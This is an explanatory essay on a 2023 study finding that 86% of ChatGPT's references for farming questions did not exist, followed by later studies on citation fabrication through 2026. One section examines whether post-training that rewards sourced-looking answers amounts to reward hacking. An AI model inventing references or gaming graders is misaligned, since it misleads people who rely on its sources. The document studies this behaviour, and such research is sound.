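# Guido Zuccon's 2023 study of the references ChatGPT invents to support its answers

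## Asking a chatbot for its sources, up to mid-2023

Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, found that 86% of the references ChatGPT gave with its answers to farming questions did not exist. Most of the real references they assessed did not support the claims ChatGPT cited them for.

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-2023 it had more than 100 million users, many of whom were asking it questions they would once have typed into a search engine. ChatGPT answered in prose instead of returning links to pages, and on request it would add a list of references in good academic format.

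Attribution means giving a source, such as a reference or a link, as evidence for a statement in an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and it answers "one week" with a link to a food-safety agency's page. The source exists if anyone can find that page. If nobody can, the reference is fabricated, or "hallucinated" in the 2023 paper's terms. The source supports the answer if the page says that hard-boiled eggs keep for one week. A page about raw eggs could exist without supporting the answer. Neither existence nor support settles whether the answer is true, because the agency could be wrong about eggs, and "one week" could be right even if the link leads nowhere.

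### Where a chatbot's references come from

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Developers train such a model on an enormous quantity of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next token. They adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After training, the model answers from these parameters, with no file of the documents to consult and no search. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

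The model writes references the same way it writes other text, by producing a likely continuation. A question about phosphorus in pasture soils, followed by a request for research articles, usually leads to some surnames and initials, a year, a title containing "phosphorus" and "soil", and a soil-science journal with a volume and page numbers. The training text contains so many examples of this pattern that the model can produce a new, correctly formatted one. Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, but nothing in the procedure checks the finished reference against a library catalogue. A reference that appeared often in the training text may well come out right, but an invented one is produced the same way and looks no different.

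In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler, Tay and colleagues traced the problem to training, in which a model learns assertions such as "The sky is blue" but not which documents contained them.

Alternatively, the software can run a search before the model answers. It sends the question to a search engine and places the text of the top results in the prompt (the text the model receives) along with the question. Researchers call this retrieve-then-read or retrieve-then-generate. The software can attach the address of a page that the search engine returned, so the reference points to a real document. That document may still not support the answer, since the model can misreport a page in its prompt.

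*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared several designs for answering questions with citations, using 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Five raters judged whether each answer was understandable and fully supported by the Wikipedia paragraph cited for it. The best system that searched before answering passed on 65.5% of the questions. Another system used PaLM, a Google model that the researchers had trained to write a Wikipedia address from memory, and software then picked a paragraph from that page. It passed on 46%, although PaLM had 540 billion parameters and the answer-writing model in the search-first system had only 3 billion. A model can therefore store some usable pointers to sources in its parameters, at least to Wikipedia pages and after training for that task, but ChatGPT's users were asking for journal articles with volume and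 page numbers.

### Why researchers wanted attribution

Attribution was attractive because it let readers check a chatbot's answer by opening the source and comparing the two, instead of researching the question from scratch. Readers could judge whether the source supported the answer without having to decide whether the answer was true, which is hard for anything but simple facts. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defined this kind of support as "attributable to identified sources", and the raters in the Google comparison used that definition.

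Researchers soon proposed and built systems that cite their evidence. Metzler and colleagues sketched one that would back each assertion with a reference, as a good Wikipedia entry does. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite, a DeepMind system that searches Google and answers with a word-for-word quotation from a page it finds. They warned that a claim with supporting evidence can still be false. Bohnet and colleagues defined attribution as a task that can be scored. Given a question, a system must return an answer and a passage from a fixed collection.

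That last condition, that *c* must come from *C*, guarantees that *c* exists, so a rater only has to judge support. GopherCite's designers guaranteed existence differently, by constraining the model to quote the retrieved page exactly. Much of the research on attribution before 2023 therefore assumed existence and focused on support. ChatGPT, answering from memory, had no collection *C* and no such constraint, but users were asking it for references anyway.

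### The authors and their earlier study of health questions

Guido Zuccon and Bevan Koopman, two of the 2023 paper's three authors, worked on search engines before they studied chatbots. Zuccon leads a laboratory at the University of Queensland that works on information retrieval, the study of how search systems find documents, and much of his research concerns people who look for health advice online. According to The University of Queensland's *Professor Guido Zuccon*, he has also been a research scientist at Google Research Australia since 2025; Google funded some of his work on health search between 2018 and 2022. Koopman works in the same field and, as Cosmos' *Asking ChatGPT a health-related question?* reported, divides his time between the university and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The third author, Razia Shaik, is an agricultural scientist at the University of Queensland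 and an expert in the crops covered by the study's questions.

Zuccon and Koopman had already tested ChatGPT once, in February 2023. For *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023), they asked it 100 questions about whether a treatment works, such as whether drinking vinegar will dissolve a fish bone stuck in the throat. The questions came from the TREC Health Misinformation track, a public test set whose organisers had used medical evidence to decide whether the answer to each question was Yes or No. ChatGPT had to answer Yes or No and then explain its answer.

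In another part of the experiment, Zuccon and Koopman imitated a system that searches before it answers. For 35 of the questions, the test set included web pages that assessors had marked as for or against the treatment. They took up to three pages of each kind per question and pasted them into the prompt one at a time. They told ChatGPT to weigh the page together with its own knowledge.

Koopman and Zuccon first ran each test once. For the conference version in December, they repeated everything ten times, averaged the results and added some conditions. The figures below come from that version, *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear* (2023), with "Unsure" counted as a wrong answer.

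| What ChatGPT received | Questions | Correct, Yes or No only | Correct, "Unsure" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 | 80% | 33% |
| The question in negative form ("X can't treat Y?") | 100 | 56% | 4% |
| The question with one web page | 35 | 63% | 28% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the Yes-or-No column, so a fall from 80% to 63% is large. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 63% comes from 35 questions and the 80% from 100, and Koopman and Zuccon do not report how ChatGPT did on those 35 without a page. Their counts work out at 105 pages in favour of a treatment and 79 against, which may help explain why ChatGPT answered Yes more often once it had a page to read. "Supporting" evidence in this experiment means evidence for the treatment, whether or not the treatment works, so a supporting page for the fish-bone question supports the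 wrong answer. Some pages were also off topic. For example, the sample supporting page for a question about folic acid and dementia opens with a study of vitamin B12.

Koopman and Zuccon also found that when a page reversed ChatGPT's answer, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time. This is better evidence because it compares answers to the same question with and without a page. The pages overturned about two correct answers for every wrong one they corrected, which is a poor result for a method many people were recommending as a cure for hallucination. But the 68% does not mean that pages were especially likely to overturn correct answers. On a Yes-or-No question, a reversed answer is wrong exactly when the original was right, so if ChatGPT starts out right about 80% of the time, even random reversals would be wrong about 80% of the time. In April 2024, when search companies were already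 adding language models to their products, Medical Xpress' *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information, study finds* (2024) quoted Zuccon's view that the interaction between the model and the search component was "still poorly understood".

In the health study, ChatGPT's explanations often referred to research studies, but Zuccon and Koopman did not ask for references and did not check the claims, because neither had the medical expertise. In February they listed both as limitations and called correct attribution a critical requirement for such systems. To investigate further, they needed a subject on which they could consult a specialist, and a set of questions with known answers and sources.

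### AgAsk and its questions

They had such a set from an earlier project on farming. Koopman, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How a Conversational Agent Might Help Farmers in the Field*, had argued that farmers could use a search system they could talk to, and between 2020 and 2022 Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation funded one, called AgAsk. *AgAsk* (Koopman, Mourad and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. A grower types a question into the messaging app Telegram, and AgAsk replies with the best-matching passages from scientific documents. Each passage comes with a link to its source document, since AgAsk finds passages and does not compose them.

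To measure how well the search worked, the team built a test collection of 86,846 documents on grain crops and soils: 4,003 reports from the Grains Research and Development Corporation and Australian state agriculture departments, and 82,843 scientific articles from a list of 33 agricultural journals. Software split the documents into about 9.4 million passages of three sentences each. The collection also includes 210 questions. To produce each one, an agricultural scientist read a randomly assigned document and wrote a question that it helped to answer. The scientist then answered the question in their own words and copied out the part of the document that supported the answer. One question asks which herbicides are effective against sowthistle, a common weed. In the answer, the scientist recommends adding a product called Balance to herbicides from either of two chemical groups. The supporting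 passage comes from a report on field trials.

Two agricultural scientists on the team, David Lawrence and Yash Dang, judged 3,948 passages for relevance to the questions. Koopman and colleagues used those judgments to score different search methods. The most accurate method placed a relevant passage among its top three results for 48 of the 50 questions they had held back for testing, so the search technology of 2022 could find real sources for questions like these.

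The two papers differ on who wrote the questions. Zuccon and colleagues credit agricultural scientists and crop growers, whereas the AgAsk paper mentions two agricultural scientists and no growers. The AgAsk team also surveyed 16 potential users about their information needs, but these were nine grain-crop specialists and seven agronomists, none of them growers. The questions are best read as specialists' versions of what growers want to know. The survey respondents mostly wanted a short or medium-length answer with links to the evidence, which is close to what the 2023 study later asked ChatGPT to provide.

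For that study the authors used the 160 questions that the AgAsk team had set aside for training its search models. Each question was derived from a document, so at least one real source existed for each answer, and a gap in the literature could not explain a lack of references from ChatGPT. It is less clear whether ChatGPT had ever processed that literature, because most of the collection consists of articles from subscription journals, and OpenAI's training text may have included few of them.

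## The 2023 study: method, results and limits

Zuccon and colleagues put the 160 questions to the web version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model and answered without looking anything up. For every question, they used the same prompt to request an answer and references to support it. The prompt listed scientific articles, articles in professional magazines, Wikipedia pages and other professional websites as acceptable sources.

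Three computer scientists then looked for the references by title. When ChatGPT cited a page on Wikipedia or another website, they looked for the title on that site. An agricultural scientist checked their work, marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong, and judged whether the references that existed supported the answers.

### The answers

The agricultural scientist marked 21 of the 160 answers correct (13.1%), 60 partly correct (37.5%) and 79 wrong (49.4%). In the abstract, Zuccon and his co-authors combine the first two groups and report that ChatGPT was correct or partly correct 50.6% of the time. That figure describes the answers, not the references, and partly correct answers make up almost three-quarters of it.

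ChatGPT had done much better in Zuccon and his colleagues' earlier health study, but there it only had to choose between Yes and No. A question such as "What can be done to control powdery mildew in mungbeans?" is much harder to answer correctly by guessing.

The question about which herbicides work against sowthistle shows why the marking needed a specialist. The expected answer, as Koopman and colleagues print it, consists mostly of mixtures. It includes combinations with Balance and also recommends adding one of several products to the herbicides that growers already use on broadleaf weeds. In the field trials behind this answer, these added products often controlled sowthistle poorly when applied alone.

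Suppose a chatbot replied with just a list of weedkillers such as 2,4-D and clopyralid. Australian growers use clopyralid on sowthistle, according to the farming news site Grain Central, which also reported a sowthistle population resistant to 2,4-D, clopyralid and dicamba. Such populations seem uncommon, since Widderick, Owen and colleagues (2024) found resistance to 2,4-D in 5% of common sowthistle populations in Australia's northern cropping region. The list would therefore be reasonable advice for many fields and useless in a few, but it would leave out the mixing that the trials showed to matter. Specialists might disagree about whether to mark it partly correct or wrong.

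### The references that did not exist

ChatGPT gave no references in 14 of its responses (9%), although the prompt required them. In most of these cases it said that it did not know the answer. In some others it answered and suggested how the user might search for evidence.

The remaining 146 answers came with 450 references, about three each. The computer scientists could not find 385 of them, or 86%.

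The fabricated references looked genuine. A typical one had an invented title but named a leading journal in the field, a real volume and issue of that journal, and well-known scientists as authors. ChatGPT also added realistic DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. Its invented Wikipedia pages had plausible names and correctly formed addresses.

Most of the parts were therefore real, and only their combination was invented. A reader who looks up the journal and the scientist will find that the journal exists, and may well find that the scientist works on that crop. The reader has to search for the title or follow the link to discover that the reference is fake.

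### Why most of the real references were Wikipedia pages

About 55 of the 65 references that existed (85%) were Wikipedia pages. Only about ten of the 450 references led to any other kind of real work, including the journal articles and professional publications a specialist would want.

Zuccon and his co-authors suggest that ChatGPT had probably processed the Wikipedia pages during training. Wikipedia's naming rules must also have helped. An article's title is usually the common name of its subject, and its web address is a fixed stem followed by that title. A model that has learned this pattern can produce a working reference for a question about soil acidity by writing "Soil pH", even if it has retained nothing from the page itself. A reference to a journal article is much harder to guess, because the title may be a dozen words long and the authors, year and volume must all match it.

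Wikipedia titles are easy to guess, so the existence of a cited page is weak evidence that it supports the answer. Bohnet and colleagues' model did far better with Wikipedia addresses written from memory, but they had trained it for the task, and an encyclopedia can answer many of the questions people type into Google. A general page about a weed or a plant disease seldom has the detail that the farming questions required.

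### Whether the real references supported the answers

The agricultural scientist's verdicts on support cover 50 references.

| | References | Share of all 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Given by ChatGPT | 450 | 100% |
| Existing | 65 | 14.4% |
| With a verdict on support | 50 | 11.1% |
| Full support | 5 | 1.1% |
| Partial support | 6 | 1.3% |
| No support | 39 | 8.7% |

The scientist found full support for about one reference in 90. Four of the five were Wikipedia pages. The fifth was a journal article, which ChatGPT cited when asked how phosphorus affects the carbon in soil after a farmer introduces a pasture. The scientist considered the article very high-quality evidence on that question. But ChatGPT's answer did not draw on the article or address phosphorus, and it was wrong.

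Counting this as full support is odd, because an article about phosphorus cannot support an answer that leaves phosphorus out. The scientist seems to have judged whether the article could answer the question, rather than whether it supported the answer given.

The rating for the powdery mildew question, by contrast, may be too low. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's page on the disease, which the scientist marked as partial support, partly because it gave many more ways to control the disease than ChatGPT had mentioned, such as genetic resistance. But a page can support everything in a short answer and still contain more. On a strict reading, the phosphorus article would drop to no support and the mildew page might rise to full support, which would leave the total at five.

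The verdict of partial support fits another case better. Asked whether high pH reduces the productivity of grain crops, ChatGPT said it does and cited a Wikipedia page. The page covered soil pH in detail but contained no direct evidence about grain crops.

Most of the 39 references that gave ChatGPT's answers no support were also Wikipedia pages. The others included publications from the US Department of Agriculture and two Australian government bodies, and a handbook unrelated to the question. ChatGPT had given the wrong authors and year for the handbook. Only four of the 50 references were journal articles, and three of those had the wrong authors and year as well. Zuccon's team could identify those three only because the titles were right.

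Zuccon and his co-authors also compared the support for each answer with its correctness. They reported some of these results as percentages, which convert to the following counts.

| Support from the reference | Answer correct | Answer partly correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Partial | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 7 | 18 | 14 |

None of the five fully supporting references came with a fully correct answer. Someone who used ChatGPT as the study did would therefore almost never have received a right answer with a source that confirms it. Zuccon and his co-authors also conclude that the lack of support did not depend on whether the answer was correct, but the table is too small to establish that. The top row has only five references, so one or two different verdicts would change the pattern.

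### Errors and gaps in the paper

Zuccon and his co-authors released the paper as a preprint, then presented it at an information retrieval conference in Beijing in November 2023. dblp's *SIGIR-AP 2023* lists the conference version at six pages, and the University of Queensland's list of publications shows no separate correction to it. The problems described here are in the preprint.

The most serious problem is that the authors give two totals for the references that exist. They count 65 when they discuss existence, but they write that they could identify 50 when they discuss support, and they do not explain what happened to the other 15. If 50 is right, ChatGPT fabricated 89% of its references instead of 86%. If 65 is right, 15 real references were never assessed for support. Even if all 15 had fully supported their answers, only 20 of the 450 references (4.4%) would have given full support,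 and 39 of the 65 real ones (60%) would have given no support at all.

The description of those 39 references contains a smaller error. The authors write that 87% were Wikipedia pages, which comes to 34 and leaves five, but they then describe six others. This discrepancy of one reference doesn't affect the result.

A more important gap is that the authors report results for only one prompt, although they write in the abstract that they also investigated how different prompts affect the answers and the evidence. The study therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT would have invented fewer references if told, for example, to leave out any it was unsure of. The choice of prompt probably mattered, because this one allowed Wikipedia pages, which supplied most of the real references. A prompt that asked for only journal articles might have produced an even higher rate of fabrication.

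Zuccon and his colleagues call their work the first systematic analysis of the references ChatGPT creates in its answers, though their bibliography includes two earlier studies of the subject. *Learning to fake it* (Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu, 2023) reported fabricated references in ChatGPT's answers to medical questions in March 2023, and Axel Hueber and Arnd Kleyer examined its references in rheumatology. In June, *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) announced a test that used prompts from every topic in a standard classification of economics.

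The farming study examined 450 references, more than either of the two studies it cites. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which reviews six earlier studies, lists 59 references for Gravel and colleagues and 19 for Hueber and Kleyer. The largest of the six covered 343. Zuccon and colleagues could fairly have claimed to combine an unusually large sample with a specialist's check of whether the references supported the answers.

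### Which results hold up

The main finding, that most of the references did not exist, is secure for the system the authors tested. Because they searched by title, they could have counted a real article as fabricated if ChatGPT had garbled its title, or an invented reference as real if its title happened to match an existing work. But they would have had to miss 160 real works for the true rate of fabrication to be as low as 50%.

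Random variation does not undermine the finding that most of the references were fabricated. Zuccon and his co-authors report one answer per question, and a second run would have produced different references because ChatGPT picks tokens partly at random. References in the same answer may also tend to be real or fabricated together, so the 450 references carry less information than 450 independent ones would. In the extreme case, they would be worth only 146 observations, one for each answer that had references, and the 95% confidence interval around the 86% fabrication rate would run from about 80% to 91%.

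The finding on support is less certain. It relies on one specialist's judgments of 50 references, so there is no way to tell how often a second specialist would have agreed, and the phosphorus and mildew cases show that the standard was not always clear. If the 50 were a random sample of such references, the share with full support could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. Still, the conclusion that most of the real references did not support the answers would hold unless a great many verdicts changed.

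The figures for correct answers also depend on that one specialist and on questions that were hard for a general chatbot, so they can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong about subjects such as cooking or history.

The 86% figure comes from one model in one specialised field, so it does not describe chatbots in general. Much of that field's literature may also have been missing from the training text. Most of the six earlier studies reported rates between 47% and 69%, but they differed in the version of ChatGPT and in how they asked for references, so the gap cannot be attributed to farming alone.

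### What the authors concluded about trust

Zuccon and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's answers to people seeking information "should not be trusted", and that legitimate-looking references are no sign that the sources exist or that the answer is correct. Their results justify both statements for specialist farming questions put to ChatGPT in 2023. The first statement is too broad to cover every kind of question, because they tested only that kind.

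Zuccon and his co-authors also suggest that ChatGPT may use good information to produce its correct answers even though it cannot cite real evidence for them. They did not test this. They could see what ChatGPT wrote but not which training documents had shaped it, so they could not tell whether a correct answer with a fabricated reference came from sound information or chance.

Zuccon and his co-authors worry most that people will see credible references and not bother to check them. This is an inference, because they measured how often the references existed and described how realistic they looked, but did not observe how readers used them. The risk may also depend on the kind of failure. A reader can expose most fabricated references in a minute by searching for the title, but has to open and read a real page to find that it does not support the answer.

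## Why models invent references, and how often they still do, 2023 to 2026

The farming study's 86% is near the top of the range for GPT-3.5. In April 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, each write 42 short literature reviews on subjects such as Brexit and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They reported in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414.

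In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) tested three chatbots using 11 published reviews of research on the rotator cuff, a part of the shoulder. They gave each chatbot the reviewers' criteria for choosing studies and asked it for studies that met them. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 55 of 139 references, GPT-4 hallucinated 34 of 119, and Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, hallucinated 95 of 104.

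| Study | Subject | A reference counted as real if | GPT-3.5 fabricated | GPT-4 fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuccon and colleagues | Grain farming | its title existed | 86% | not tested |
| Walters and Wilder | 42 general topics | title and authors matched or nearly matched | 55% | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | Rotator cuff | at most one of title, first author and year was wrong | 39.6% | 28.6% |

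In one test, GPT-4 also labelled most of the references it invented. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) found in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* that 39% of GPT-3.5's references and 23% of GPT-4's were fictional. GPT-4 labelled 84% of its fictional references as fictional, while GPT-3.5 labelled only 12%. About 34% of all GPT-3.5's references were therefore fictional and unlabelled, compared with less than 4% of GPT-4's.

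### Why the figures for GPT-3.5 differ

The rates vary partly because the studies counted hallucinations differently. In the farming study, ChatGPT gave the wrong authors and year for some real articles, which Chelli and colleagues would probably have counted as hallucinated. Their rule was looser about titles, since an invented one could pass if the first author and year matched a real paper.

The rule for matching references to database records can greatly change the measured failure rate. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models against three scholarly databases. The failure rate was 41.7% when Naser required a close match and 17.4% with a looser one. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Naser had an AI model with web search check 75 of the borderline references, and it found that 71 were real.

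Fabrication rates also depend on the type of source. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books, which made up about a third of its references. Wikipedia pages also lowered the fabrication rate in the farming study. Without them it would be above 95%, since only about ten of the other references existed. Excluding books and Wikipedia pages shrinks the gap between the two studies from 31 points to a little over 20.

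Field and prompt probably account for much of the rest. Naser gave the same ten models the same kinds of request in four fields, and the fabrication rate ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Prompts can also differ in how many real works would fit the request. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five scholarly sources on a broad subject such as Brexit, so any well-known book on it would do. Far fewer works would fit a question about when awnless barnyard grass germinates. Nobody varied these factors one at a time on GPT-3.5, so it is impossible to say how many percentage points each contributed.

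### Why the parts are right and the whole is wrong

A reference is correct only if its parts belong together, and a model can reproduce common parts without having memorized which ones go together. Prominent researchers' surnames and leading journals' names occur often in text about a topic, and a journal's volume number follows from the year. Page numbers and titles are harder to reproduce. Page numbers are close to arbitrary, and unless the training text repeated a particular title often enough to make it stand out, the model will probably assemble a new one from the field's usual phrases.

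The errors fit this account. In the farming study, the invented page ranges often fell inside the volume ChatGPT named but cut across article boundaries. Only 2% of the articles GPT-3.5 fabricated for Walters and Wilder were attributed to invented journals. Among its real references, 6% had an error in the title, while 34% of the articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number.

Models should therefore invent fewer references on familiar subjects. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. Naser gives the fabrication rates as 6% for major depression and 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

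Repeating a request also helps separate real references from invented ones. Naser sent each request to each model three times. Of the references that appeared in at least two of the three answers, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. A model tends to reproduce a reference it has retained the same way each time, while the ones it invents can vary endlessly.

### Facts that appear only once

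Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated language model will inevitably invent some statements about arbitrary facts. Calibrated roughly means that the model produces statements about as often as they occur in natural text. Facts are arbitrary when no rule or pattern reveals which ones are true, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of what a particular person ate for lunch on a particular day.

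A training set might contain one million statements about people's lunches, of which 300,000 describe a lunch that no other statement mentions. Statisticians have long used the share of items seen exactly once, here 30%, to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. About 30% of future true statements should therefore describe lunches missing from the training set. To match natural text, a calibrated model must also describe unfamiliar lunches about 30% of the time. But it has no information to distinguish the real ones from plausible false ones, and because the false ones are vastly more numerous, nearly all of these descriptions will be false.

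The exact result subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the hallucination rate is no lower than

share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

where *n* is the number of training documents. Suppose that the model's miscalibration is 2% and that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 30% − 2% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 27%.

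The proof assumes that each document states at most one such fact, that the training text contains no errors, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. It also assumes that the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change. The first two assumptions simplify the problem in the model's favour, since real training text contains many mistakes. The assumption about unseen statements is more restrictive, because many real facts follow patterns. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally and found that its size varied with the model and the data, so the bound is better read as a minimum than as a prediction.

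Kalai and Vempala do not think their theorem forces models to invent references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once in the training data. They suggest that models may invent references because their parameters have limited capacity and must store much besides article titles. The theorem might still apply to obscure farming reports, which a training set could easily contain once or not at all.

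### Grading that rewards a guess

A model could avoid inventing references by admitting when it does not know one. Developers can encourage this in post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and suits human preferences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

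Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then score 0.1 − 8.1, or −8 on average, so "I don't know" would be the better choice. They also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline everything else.

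The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows what a model would do if training pushed it towards the highest score on these tests. Experiments are needed to find out whether that pressure causes models to invent references.

### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi published such an experiment, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, in November 2026. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If post-training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, it could teach a model to invent them.

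Naboulsi wrote down the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting any data. The 900 questions covered US court cases, scientific papers and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no real source. Twelve openly available models from three families answered every question under each of four prompts. Each family included a base model, which had not gone through post-training, and versions from three later stages. One prompt added nothing to the question, another asked for at least two academic citations, a third invited the model to admit uncertainty, and the last asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

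The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Length alone does not explain the difference, because post-trained models fabricated citations far less often when the prompt only asked for a longer answer. Naboulsi later added three models, which reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much as the post-trained models did. The rise in post-trained models is therefore well supported, but not all base models show a fall. The low rates for the original base models are also not evidence of accuracy, since those models rarely cited anything.

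Naboulsi also expected post-training to increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to have retained it. Fabrication rose steeply on all three kinds of question, but no more on the obscure ones than on the others. The original twelve models gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, but the larger set gave 83% and the effect still did not appear.

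Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Post-trained models follow instructions better, so a model that complies with "cite sources" and cannot look any up will invent some, even if training never rewarded invention. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because an AI judge classified most of the citations and only Naboulsi checked a sample of its labels. In that sample, about a fifth of the citations labeled fabricated were real.

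ChatGPT was a post-trained model, and the 2023 prompt required it to give evidence, including volume and page numbers. It probably gave many references that it would otherwise have left out. The ten models Naser tested gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for any. The 2023 prompt also gave ChatGPT no alternative to citing something. When Naboulsi told models in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% when the prompt contained only the question.

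A gentler prompt would not necessarily have lowered the 86%. That figure is a share of references, so it could have stayed the same even if ChatGPT had offered half as many. Naboulsi instead counted answers with at least one fabricated citation, and that number rises when models cite more.

### Newer models in 2026

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models, none of which could search, to supply it in full. They then looked for each title in four indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if no paper matched.

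Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a fabricated reference. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to answer. For the five models released in 2026, the fabrication rate was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

Many references to real papers still contained errors. Where the identifier worked, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the list of authors only 52%. The model typically gave the correct first author and then invented the coauthors. This may be because papers often cite a work by its first author and "et al.", so the training text repeats that name far more often than the others.

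| | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among those | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable details. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated only 13.0% and almost never declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined more than 3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward abstaining, as Opus 4.8 did.

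These results and the farming study's measure different things, so together they do not show a trend. The 86% is a share of the references ChatGPT gave for farming questions, which could include Wikipedia pages, while the 35.3% is a share of responses to requests for one particular biomedical reference. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabrication they had found in print, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap. They also did not check whether the real papers supported the passages.

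Tests of older and newer models on the same task are better evidence of progress, and they point to large but uneven gains. In Walters and Wilder's study, the share of invented references fell from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4. Under Naser's stricter rule, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5.

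More computation before answering also helps. In October 2026, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis reported a test in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, in which GPT-5.5 suggested 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, without searching. The researchers could verify 78.3% of the references at the low setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, and 84.8% at the high setting. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were possible matches. References with no acceptable match were not necessarily fabricated. The task was also easier than filling a specific citation gap, since GPT-5.5 could choose any relevant work, including famous ones.

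At the high setting, the summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning more often mentioned checking. But among answers at the same setting, those whose summaries mentioned more checking did not consistently have more verifiable references. How much checking a model describes is therefore a poor guide to whether its references exist.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and OpenAI had a newer model by the time the results appeared. Mobini and colleagues used that model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to help write their paper. The best models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these figures.

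### Fabricated references in published papers

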